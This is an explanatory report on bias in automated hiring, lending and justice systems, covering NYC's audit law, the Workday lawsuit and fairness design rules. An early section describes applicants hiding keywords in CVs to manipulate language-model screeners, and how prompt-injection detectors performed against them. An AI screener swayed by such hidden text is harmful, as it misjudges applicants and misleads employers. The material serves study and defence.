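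The true rate could be lower, because the researchers estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 14% of the detector's flags were wrong. It could also be higher. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 CVs that two detectors had passed, but a sample of that size cannot rule out hidden text in as many as 3% of the CVs passed, which would be several times the number the detectors caught.

CV manipulation is not clearly becoming more common either. In the data set that covers the longest period, the share of flagged CVs was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Employers may still be receiving more manipulated CVs, because the total number of applications is growing.

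General-purpose tools for detecting prompt injection did badly because hidden keywords look like ordinary CV text. In a test with 100 manipulated CVs among 10,000, one tool found only seven. Another found 87 but flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 unmanipulated ones. Zhang and colleagues' detectors did much better by comparing the extracted text with what a person would see on the page.

An employer that detects hidden text in a CV should discard that text and assess the rest. If it rejects every flagged applicant, it will also reject honest people whose CV template or file conversion left invisible text behind. Unlike a stricter cutoff, discarding the text does not force honest applicants to spend extra time or money to compete.

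This study does not show whether hidden text helps applicants, because the CVs came without hiring outcomes and the researchers chose not to test the attacks on working systems.

### Models that prefer AI-written CVs

Applicants can also gain an advantage without hiding anything. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common. Each model then compared its own versions with the originals. Most models strongly favored their own, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

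Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the employer's model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If an applicant with a self-written CV had a 10% chance of being shortlisted, one who used the employer's model would have a 12.3% to 16% chance. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

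Applicants were not always penalised for using a different model from the employer's. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred CVs it had written to those written by some other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference among AI-written CVs. For most applicants, whether they use a model at all may therefore matter more than which one they use.

This preference makes an applicant's chances depend partly on access to a tool, which is the situation Hu and colleagues describe. The tool may be cheap, but applicants need to know that it helps. A test that changes only the name on a CV, like those used to find racial bias, would not reveal the problem.

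Xu and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore who or what had written a CV, and combining their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These remedies reduced the models' preference for their own writing by 17% to 63%. The results come from simulated hiring with models from 2024, so they do not show how many real applicants have lost interviews because of this preference.

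## Audits and human reviewers as safeguards

Most of the failures described so far came to light because somebody compared a system's results across groups. Since 2023, New York City has required many employers to pay for such a comparison. Employers also commonly have a person review their software's recommendations. The audits the city requires have revealed little about most employers, and reviewers often follow a system's biased recommendations or add bias of their own.

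### What Local Law 144 covers

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

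The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. That means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software to rank applicants, and only one needs an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to experience.

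New York City's audit requirement covers screening as well as final hiring decisions, but not searching a database for people to invite to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer is responsible for having the tool audited, even when a vendor built and runs it.

### The impact ratio

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Like the adverse impact ratio in lending, this ratio compares selection rates, and its benchmark is always the most selected group. *The Rules of the City of New York* includes a worked example.

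| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

No sex or race has a ratio below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, but one combination of the two does, a group of 17 women. The requirement to check combinations is therefore useful. However, an auditor is allowed to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. The rule makes statistical sense, because one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. Selecting one more of these women would have raised theirs to 0.90. But the rule also leaves the smallest groups with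 the least protection. The audits that Wright and colleagues collected omitted a fifth of all ratios on these grounds, mostly those of indigenous groups.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In the city's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The law lets the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

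### What the ratio misses

An impact ratio does not show whether a tool can identify good candidates. Software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

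Applicants who did not state their race or sex are left out altogether, and the city forbids auditors to estimate the missing details. In the first example, the tool assessed 250 such people. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much such gaps could matter. If x applicants have no recorded race, a group's true selection rate lies within these limits:

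selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The selection rate for the Black applicants above could be as low as 170/640 (27%) or as high as 420/640 (66%). If the white selection rate stays at 51.7%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. These extremes require all 250 people of unknown race to be Black. If only 15% of them are, as among the applicants whose race is known, the ratio could still be as low as 0.77.

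Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the number of applicants with missing data was known, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder one.

Auditors may learn little about an employer from the data they do have. A vendor can pool records from many customers, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. When there are too few records, auditors can use test data, and the city has set no standards for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

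### Why silence cannot be interpreted

To find out how many employers had published audits, Wright and colleagues began with companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added leading internship providers and employers already known to have posted audits. They removed companies far from New York and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the companies' websites and job listings as an applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

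Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so it may not represent all employers in the city.

The study cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. It may have notified applicants by email, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

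Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which can cost far more than the fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These findings are consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, but do not prove that they do.

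In the larger collection, 53% of Gerchick and colleagues' audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are closer than they seem because a single audit can contain many ratios. The city's example has 23, and if each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8 (nine in 386), 42% of such audits would include at least one.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

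Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the way companies posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. The problems are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated. The comparison also covers only companies known to have published an audit, so it provides no evidence about the much larger number that had published nothing.

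The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Applicants would also struggle to know what to complain about, because a missing audit may be legal. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for unreported violations or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified.

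Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has gone beyond requiring disclosure and prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Showing the auditor a fairer copy

An auditor who cannot examine the real model may accept a simpler surrogate that imitates it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could exploit this to fairwash a model, which means promoting the false perception that it respects ethical values. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, explanations misled people by omitting race and gender. A fairwashed surrogate can also mislead an auditor who measures the gap between groups.

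Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate that rejects 10 of the approved men and approves 10 more women would approve 50 of each. It would match the model on 180 of 200 decisions, a fidelity of 90%, but hide the gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate with high fidelity can therefore still conceal a disparity if its few disagreements with the model all make the company look fairer.

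Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search for such surrogates. Their program looks for short lists of rules that minimise:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × gap between groups + λ × number of rules

Raising β makes the surrogate look fairer but match the real model less closely. Of the many lists generated, only those with less than half the real model's gap in selection rates were kept, and the one that matched the real model most closely was chosen.

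| Data | Real model's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes of men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The second surrogate gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, which a careful auditor should notice. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. The program was tested on women whom the income model had rejected. For each of them, it found rules that gave the same result and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

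This was a laboratory demonstration and does not show that any company has done the same. The obvious defence is for auditors to run the real model on cases they choose. But Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that Local Law 144 leaves auditors to work out how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect. Employers and their auditors usually have no direct access to the vendor's model. Relman Colfax, by contrast, could train and compare alternative versions of Upstart's model, while Guidehouse had to work from totals that Meta supplied.

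Even an honest impact ratio can be misleading when a person makes the final decision, because the ratio describes what the tool recommended.

### What human reviewers do with a recommendation

In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025). There is a reasonable case for such review, because a person may have information the model lacks, can recognise an absurd result, and can be asked to reconsider.

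There is evidence that reviewers can catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not depend on the score because they could also draw on the call itself and the family's records.

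Reviewers can also treat the same score differently depending on the person being scored. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge the algorithm's accuracy. Seeing the score tended to raise the risk they predicted for Black defendants and lower it for white defendants.

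In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied a 2011 Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Among defendants with moderate scores, Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Suppose the default applies to 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same score, and judges override it for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants. The recommendations are the same for both groups, so an audit of the software would miss the gap of 10 percentage points in the judges' decisions.

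In hiring, by contrast, a biased tool can influence people who would otherwise have chosen fairly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs with advice from a simulated AI. Each set of CVs came from two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose.

| Advice | Participants' choices |
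|---|---|
| None, or from an unbiased AI | White and non-white candidates at equal rates |
| From a moderately biased AI | Followed the AI's preference, whichever group it favoured |
| From a severely biased AI | The AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time |

Human Resources Director's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that even when the AI's advice was severely biased, people's choices were slightly less biased than the advice. Some people who thought the advice was poor were still influenced by it.

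The experiment is a hard test of human review because the qualified candidates were closely matched. Participants saw no harm in following the AI's advice, and they might have resisted it if the AI had preferred a clearly weaker candidate. They also weren't filling real jobs. But a small bias decides the outcome mainly when candidates are closely matched, and no single choice between such candidates looks wrong.

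Together, these studies suggest that review works best when reviewers have their own information about a case and can see the error in it. It works badly against bias that appears only across hundreds of decisions. Reviewers can be prepared for this to some extent. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job if they took a test of unconscious associations before screening. An employer can also record how often reviewers override the software for each group, which would reveal a pattern like the one in Kentucky.

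Local Law 144 does not require an audit if an employer says its human reviewers give more weight to other factors than to the software's output. However, Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that the software may still determine whom those reviewers choose.

### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 places no duty on the companies that sell hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether such a company can be liable for discrimination under other laws. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

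Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, age, disability and, as of this year, sex. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) summarises the court's several preliminary rulings. In July 2024 the court held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools. It contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the program's maker takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools, as the plaintiffs describe them, recommend some candidates and reject others, which is work that employers traditionally do themselves.

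In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, because screening on criteria an employer chose counts as the employer's own act. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*).

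Two later disputes concerned evidence. In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests of one tool, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records, which belong to the employers. In July, its latest ruling confirmed that Workday does not possess those records in the legal sense, even though it stores them on its servers. A vendor can therefore test its product for bias and withhold the results from the applicants who are suing it and the employers who rely on it.

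On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims and to deny the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class action. The court has not yet ruled. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's arguments. Workday says that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the group. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

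Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not done so. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who were hired had little reason to join the lawsuit. A proper test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features. That comparison requires records that the court declined to order Workday to produce.

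Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Her decision will determine whether the applicants can continue as a group, but it won't settle whether the software discriminated against them.

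## What the failures imply for design

Audits and human reviewers miss many of these failures, so preventing them depends heavily on how an institution designs a system. Researchers disagree about what needs to change. Some would write better constraints, some would redesign the institution that uses the model, and some would not make certain predictions at all.

### Protecting the worst-off group

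A model can satisfy an equal-error rule by predicting badly for everyone. Minimax fairness rules this out by asking for the model whose worst group error is lowest:

minimise maxₐ errorₐ(h)

Here errorₐ(h) is the share of group a that model h gets wrong. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, also propose a looser version, in which the designer sets a ceiling γ on every group's error:

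minimise error(h), subject to errorₐ(h) ≤ γ for every group a

A no-harm rule protects what each group already has. If h₀ is a baseline, such as the model now in use, any replacement must satisfy:

errorₐ(h) ≤ errorₐ(h₀) for every group a

Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B, and the lender is considering four models to replace its current one.

| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average error | Rule that selects it |
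|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 9% | 20% | 11.2% | |
| 1 | 7% | 19% | 9.4% | Lowest average error |
| 2 | 9% | 17% | 10.6% | No harm, then smallest gap |
| 3 | 12% | 15% | 12.6% | Minimax |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 16.0% | Equal error |

The equal-error rule selects model 4, although model 3 is more accurate for both groups. In general, if a model has the same error for every group, the minimax model's highest group error cannot exceed that error, so no group does worse under minimax. But model 3 raises group A's error from 9% to 12%, which the no-harm rule forbids. An error ceiling of 17% would select model 2.

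On the COMPAS records, Diana and colleagues' minimax model had an error rate of about 32.5% for its worst group and as low as 29.5% for others. A method that equalised error rates raised them to between 38% and 39% for every group, including those that had started with the highest rates. These figures come from the training records, and error rates for new defendants could differ.

The minimax procedure trains a model, gives more weight to the groups it predicts worst, and repeats. It does not need the protected attribute when making decisions, and the groups can overlap. However, the final system chooses at random among the models from all the rounds, so two identical applicants can get different answers.

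Minimax also lets the group that is hardest to predict dominate the design, even if extra effort barely helps that group. With three groups, a model with errors of 30%, 12% and 10% ties with one at 30%, 28% and 25%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-highest error next, and so on. Errors are also hard to measure precisely in small groups. With 100 records and a true error of 15%, the measured error has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the data cannot reliably rank models that differ by one point.

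Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, instead compare each group's gain with the largest gain possible for that group:

relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Han and colleagues choose the model whose smallest relative improvement across groups is largest. A group's relative improvement is the share of the possible reduction in error that the model achieves. If a group's baseline error is 20%, the best possible is 10% and the model achieves 14%, the relative improvement is 60%. The baseline scores zero for every group, so if it is among the available models, the chosen model cannot have a higher error than the baseline for any group.

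Han and colleagues tested their rule by predicting incomes in North Dakota from age. A rival rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best possible result, captured 82% of the possible gain for non-white workers. But its predictions for white workers were worse than guessing the average income for everyone. Han and colleagues' rule captured 57% of the possible gain for each group. The baseline was that crude guess, so the guarantee means little in practice unless an institution uses its existing process as the baseline.

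### How much a no-harm rule can achieve

No-harm rules leave less room for improvement than they seem to. If the baseline already has the lowest average error of any available model, any model that lowers one group's error must raise another's, since otherwise its average would be lower than the baseline's. In the table, model 1 has the lowest average error, and every other model fails a no-harm test against it. A designer who wants to help one group without hurting another therefore needs better data, features or training, not just a new constraint.

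*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found something similar in practice. It compared 12 methods for reducing bias with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image data sets, and many of them did not reliably beat ordinary training. The most dependable approach was to train on altered copies of the images, which narrowed gaps without reducing accuracy. Loan files are very different from images, but Blattner and Nelson's mortgage estimates suggest the same conclusion.

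The main objection to a no-harm rule is that the baseline may be unjust. If one group has long had an unfair advantage in a contest for a fixed number of places, the rule preserves that advantage. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified in such cases. They prefer a minimum standard, such as an approval rate of at least 60% for every group. On census income data, they raised women's rate of favourable decisions to match men's without lowering the men's rate. This approach typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does. In lending, it could also mean approving more people who default. An employer with 20 interviews to offer cannot raise one group's rate without lowering another's.

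A rule about errors can also fail to account for how predictions affect people. In a COMPAS example, Baumann required high-risk predictions to be equally reliable for both groups. This lowered the threshold for non-Caucasian defendants, so applying the "fair" rule would detain more people from the disadvantaged group.

### Changing the institution around the model

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace rather than of the software used there. They describe five "traps" that designers fall into when they leave out this context.

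The "framing trap" is to model only part of the system. A vendor might promise that certain risk thresholds will keep racial disparities below a set limit. But if judges follow only some of the recommendations, they effectively change the thresholds, and disparities may exceed the limit even if the judges are unbiased. If they override the tool more often for one race, as Albright found in Kentucky, the promise may be worthless.

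The "portability trap" is reusing a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

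The other traps are to ignore how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, to assume that the best solution must involve technology, and to treat fairness as purely mathematical. For example, the same dismissal can be legal or illegal depending on the employer's reason, and a measure based only on outcomes cannot detect the difference.

This critique points to three choices outside the model. One is which outcome to predict, and the repaired health label shows how much this choice can matter. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for designers to answer in writing about whether the task is legitimate and the data suit it.

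Another design choice is the action that a score triggers. A false alarm that leads to a reminder call wastes a few minutes, but one that leads to detention can make someone lose their job. Wang and colleagues suggest helping defendants get to court instead of punishing those predicted to miss their hearings.

The third is the right to contest a decision. People need to see the data about them, understand the reason for the result and have someone correct mistakes. This takes staff time. Suppose software saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, or about 1,670 hours in total. If 5% of people appeal and each review takes three hours, the reviews take 1,500 hours, nearly all of the time saved. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they studied gave people a satisfactory right to contest decisions.

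Selbst and colleagues admit that including everyone who interacts with a tool would make the design unmanageable. They recommend including at least one technical element and one social one. Narrow technical fixes can also work better than their critique might suggest. For instance, editing a language model's activations greatly reduced hiring gaps without any change to the employer, though it also changed how many people got interviews.

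### A better model or more caseworkers?

An agency can often help more people by hiring staff than by improving its predictions. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with a "prediction-access ratio":

ratio = extra people found by expanding capacity / extra people found by improving prediction

If the ratio is 2, extra capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

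Suppose an agency has 10,000 jobseekers and wants to find the 2,000 most at risk of long-term unemployment. Its model explains 25% of the variation in outcomes, and its caseworkers can interview 2,000 people. If outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' formula gives these results.

| Option | Interviews | Variation explained | Share of the 2,000 found |
|---|---|---|---|
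| Current system | 2,000 | 25% | 44% |
| More caseworkers | 4,000 | 25% | 69% |
| Better model | 2,000 | 45% | 54% |

Extra interviews find 25 more people in every 100, while the better model finds 11 more, a ratio of about 2.4. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues confirmed the general pattern on records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where larger expansions of capacity had an even greater advantage.

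Prediction can still be useful. If the agency chose people at random, it would find 20% of those most at risk. A model that explained only 5% of the variation would raise this to 29%, nearly as large a gain as the one from increasing the variation explained from 25% to 45%. A simple model can therefore be worth having even when a better one isn't worth the cost. The analysis assumes that a needless interview does no harm, so it does not apply to fraud investigations like Amsterdam's.

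Limited staff capacity can also make arguments about ethical priorities irrelevant. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, chose a single threshold for everyone by assigning weights to missed cases, false alarms and gaps between groups. If this threshold flagged more people than staff could handle, they raised it until the number fitted. In more than 80% of the configurations they tested, the capacity limit set the final threshold, so changing the weights made no difference. The figure depends on the limits they chose and on benchmark data, but any agency with too few staff can face the same problem.

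### The case against some predictions

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about them. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight, including COMPAS, Upstart's lending model, HireVue's hiring platform and a tool that helps officials in Allegheny County decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

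They raise seven objections, several of which match failures described earlier: poor labels, changed conditions, conflicting fairness measures and gaming. They add that many social outcomes are inherently hard to predict, and that even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a model might correctly predict that a student will leave school because the family is moving, but extra tutoring would not prevent it.

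Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "illegitimate by default", meaning that an institution must justify a system before using it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. They do not want to ban all such systems, but they would require stronger justification from a government than from a private company, and for a system used to detain people than for one used to advertise holidays.

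Some of their evidence is strong. COMPAS, with access to 137 features, was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise, and a model with two features was nearly as accurate. Epic, a health technology company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An outside study measured an AUC of 0.63 after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool.

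Other evidence favours prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) reports that a model identified 10% to 20% more US police officers at risk of harmful incidents than the existing warning system, with 50% to 60% fewer false positives. The pretrial algorithm in Green and Chen's experiment also outperformed the people who saw its scores.

Wang and colleagues also overstate how hard the flaws are to remove. The new health label removed most of one flaw, although they argue that technical fixes cannot remove them. More than half of the 56 entries in their table of eight systems and seven flaws rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy. Their definition also leaves out some troubling systems, such as Smart Check, which learned from officials' past judgements rather than from later outcomes.

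One alternative to prediction is a partial lottery, which sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. If 300 qualified people apply for 100 places, each has a one-in-three chance, whatever their group. This avoids overstating how well outcomes can be predicted, but someone still has to set the standard, and a lottery would be a poor way to decide bail. Another alternative is to use rules based on categories, such as income and number of children. These rules are easier to understand and contest, but they can be crude, and well-organised groups can lobby for special treatment. The evidence supports making institutions justify their predictions, but it does not support assuming that the alternatives will always do better.

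### Five steps, in order

The first step is to compare the proposed model with the existing process, a simple rule and extra staff. The COMPAS and police examples show that such comparisons can favor either the model or an alternative. For this comparison, the institution has to record current decisions, outcomes and gaps between groups, ideally for several months before it buys anything. The main objection, which Anke van der Vliet raised in Amsterdam, is that doing better than a discriminatory process proves little. The institution can meet it by also setting minimum standards for any process.

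If the model passes, the institution should test privacy and fairness together, because tests by Chang and Shokri and by Suleymanov and colleagues showed that a safeguard for one can damage the other. Designers can train four versions of the model: ordinary, private, fair, and both private and fair. They should then report each group's accuracy and exposure to attack. They also need to tune the ordinary version properly, or they may credit a constraint with gains that came from better tuning. This testing multiplies the computing required, and it uses the sensitive data that privacy rules are meant to limit.

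The third step is a live trial with a stopping rule fixed in advance. The rule might end the trial if the model wrongly flags many more people in any group than caseworkers do. After Amsterdam's pilot, officials disagreed about whether the bias was bad enough to stop.

Such a trial can require many people. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 10% of a group and the model wrongly flags 13%. The city needs about 1,770 people from that group under each process to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Amsterdam's whole pilot included fewer people than that. The rule must also set when staff will check the results, because checking five times at the 5% level raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

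A trial can harm the people in it, but going straight to full use would expose many more people to the same risks. Selbst and colleagues advise studying a tool's likely effects before using it, particularly when the stakes are high. Before a trial, an institution can run the model without acting on its results.

During the trial, the institution should measure what happens to people as well as whether predictions come true. One hospital model rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted, because doctors had given them intensive care. Using the score to withhold that care would have endangered them. Useful measures include wrongful investigations, new debts and the number of people in each group who receive help. Counting people rather than impressions also showed the advantage of budget splitting over Meta's system.

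To learn whether the model caused a change, the institution can randomly assign some cases to the model and the rest to the existing process. The main drawback is delay, since it can take years to see whether a borrower repays a loan. Critics can also object that tracking people for years invades their privacy, so the institution should collect only the outcomes it needs.

The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the system is in use. Upstart warns that its models may not predict loan performance accurately in a bad economy. Fairness also depends on other companies' decisions, and *Fairness under Competition* (2025) shows that making each competing model fairer can make the overall result less fair.

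Suppose the same 100 good borrowers from group A and 100 from group B apply to two lenders. Both lenders refuse the same ten people in A. Each refuses 20 people in B, but only ten of them are refused by both. Each lender treats B worse, yet 90 people in each group can get a loan from at least one lender. If both lenders then equalise their approval rates by approving the ten people in B they had both refused, all 100 people in B can get a loan, but still only 90 in A. Each lender now looks fair on its own, but the two groups no longer have equal access to loans.

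A lender cannot detect such a gap from its own records, so a regulator would have to combine data from several companies. Monitoring also requires collecting protected attributes repeatedly, which adds to the privacy risk. It detects harm only after people have suffered it, so someone needs the authority to switch the system off and a working process to replace it.
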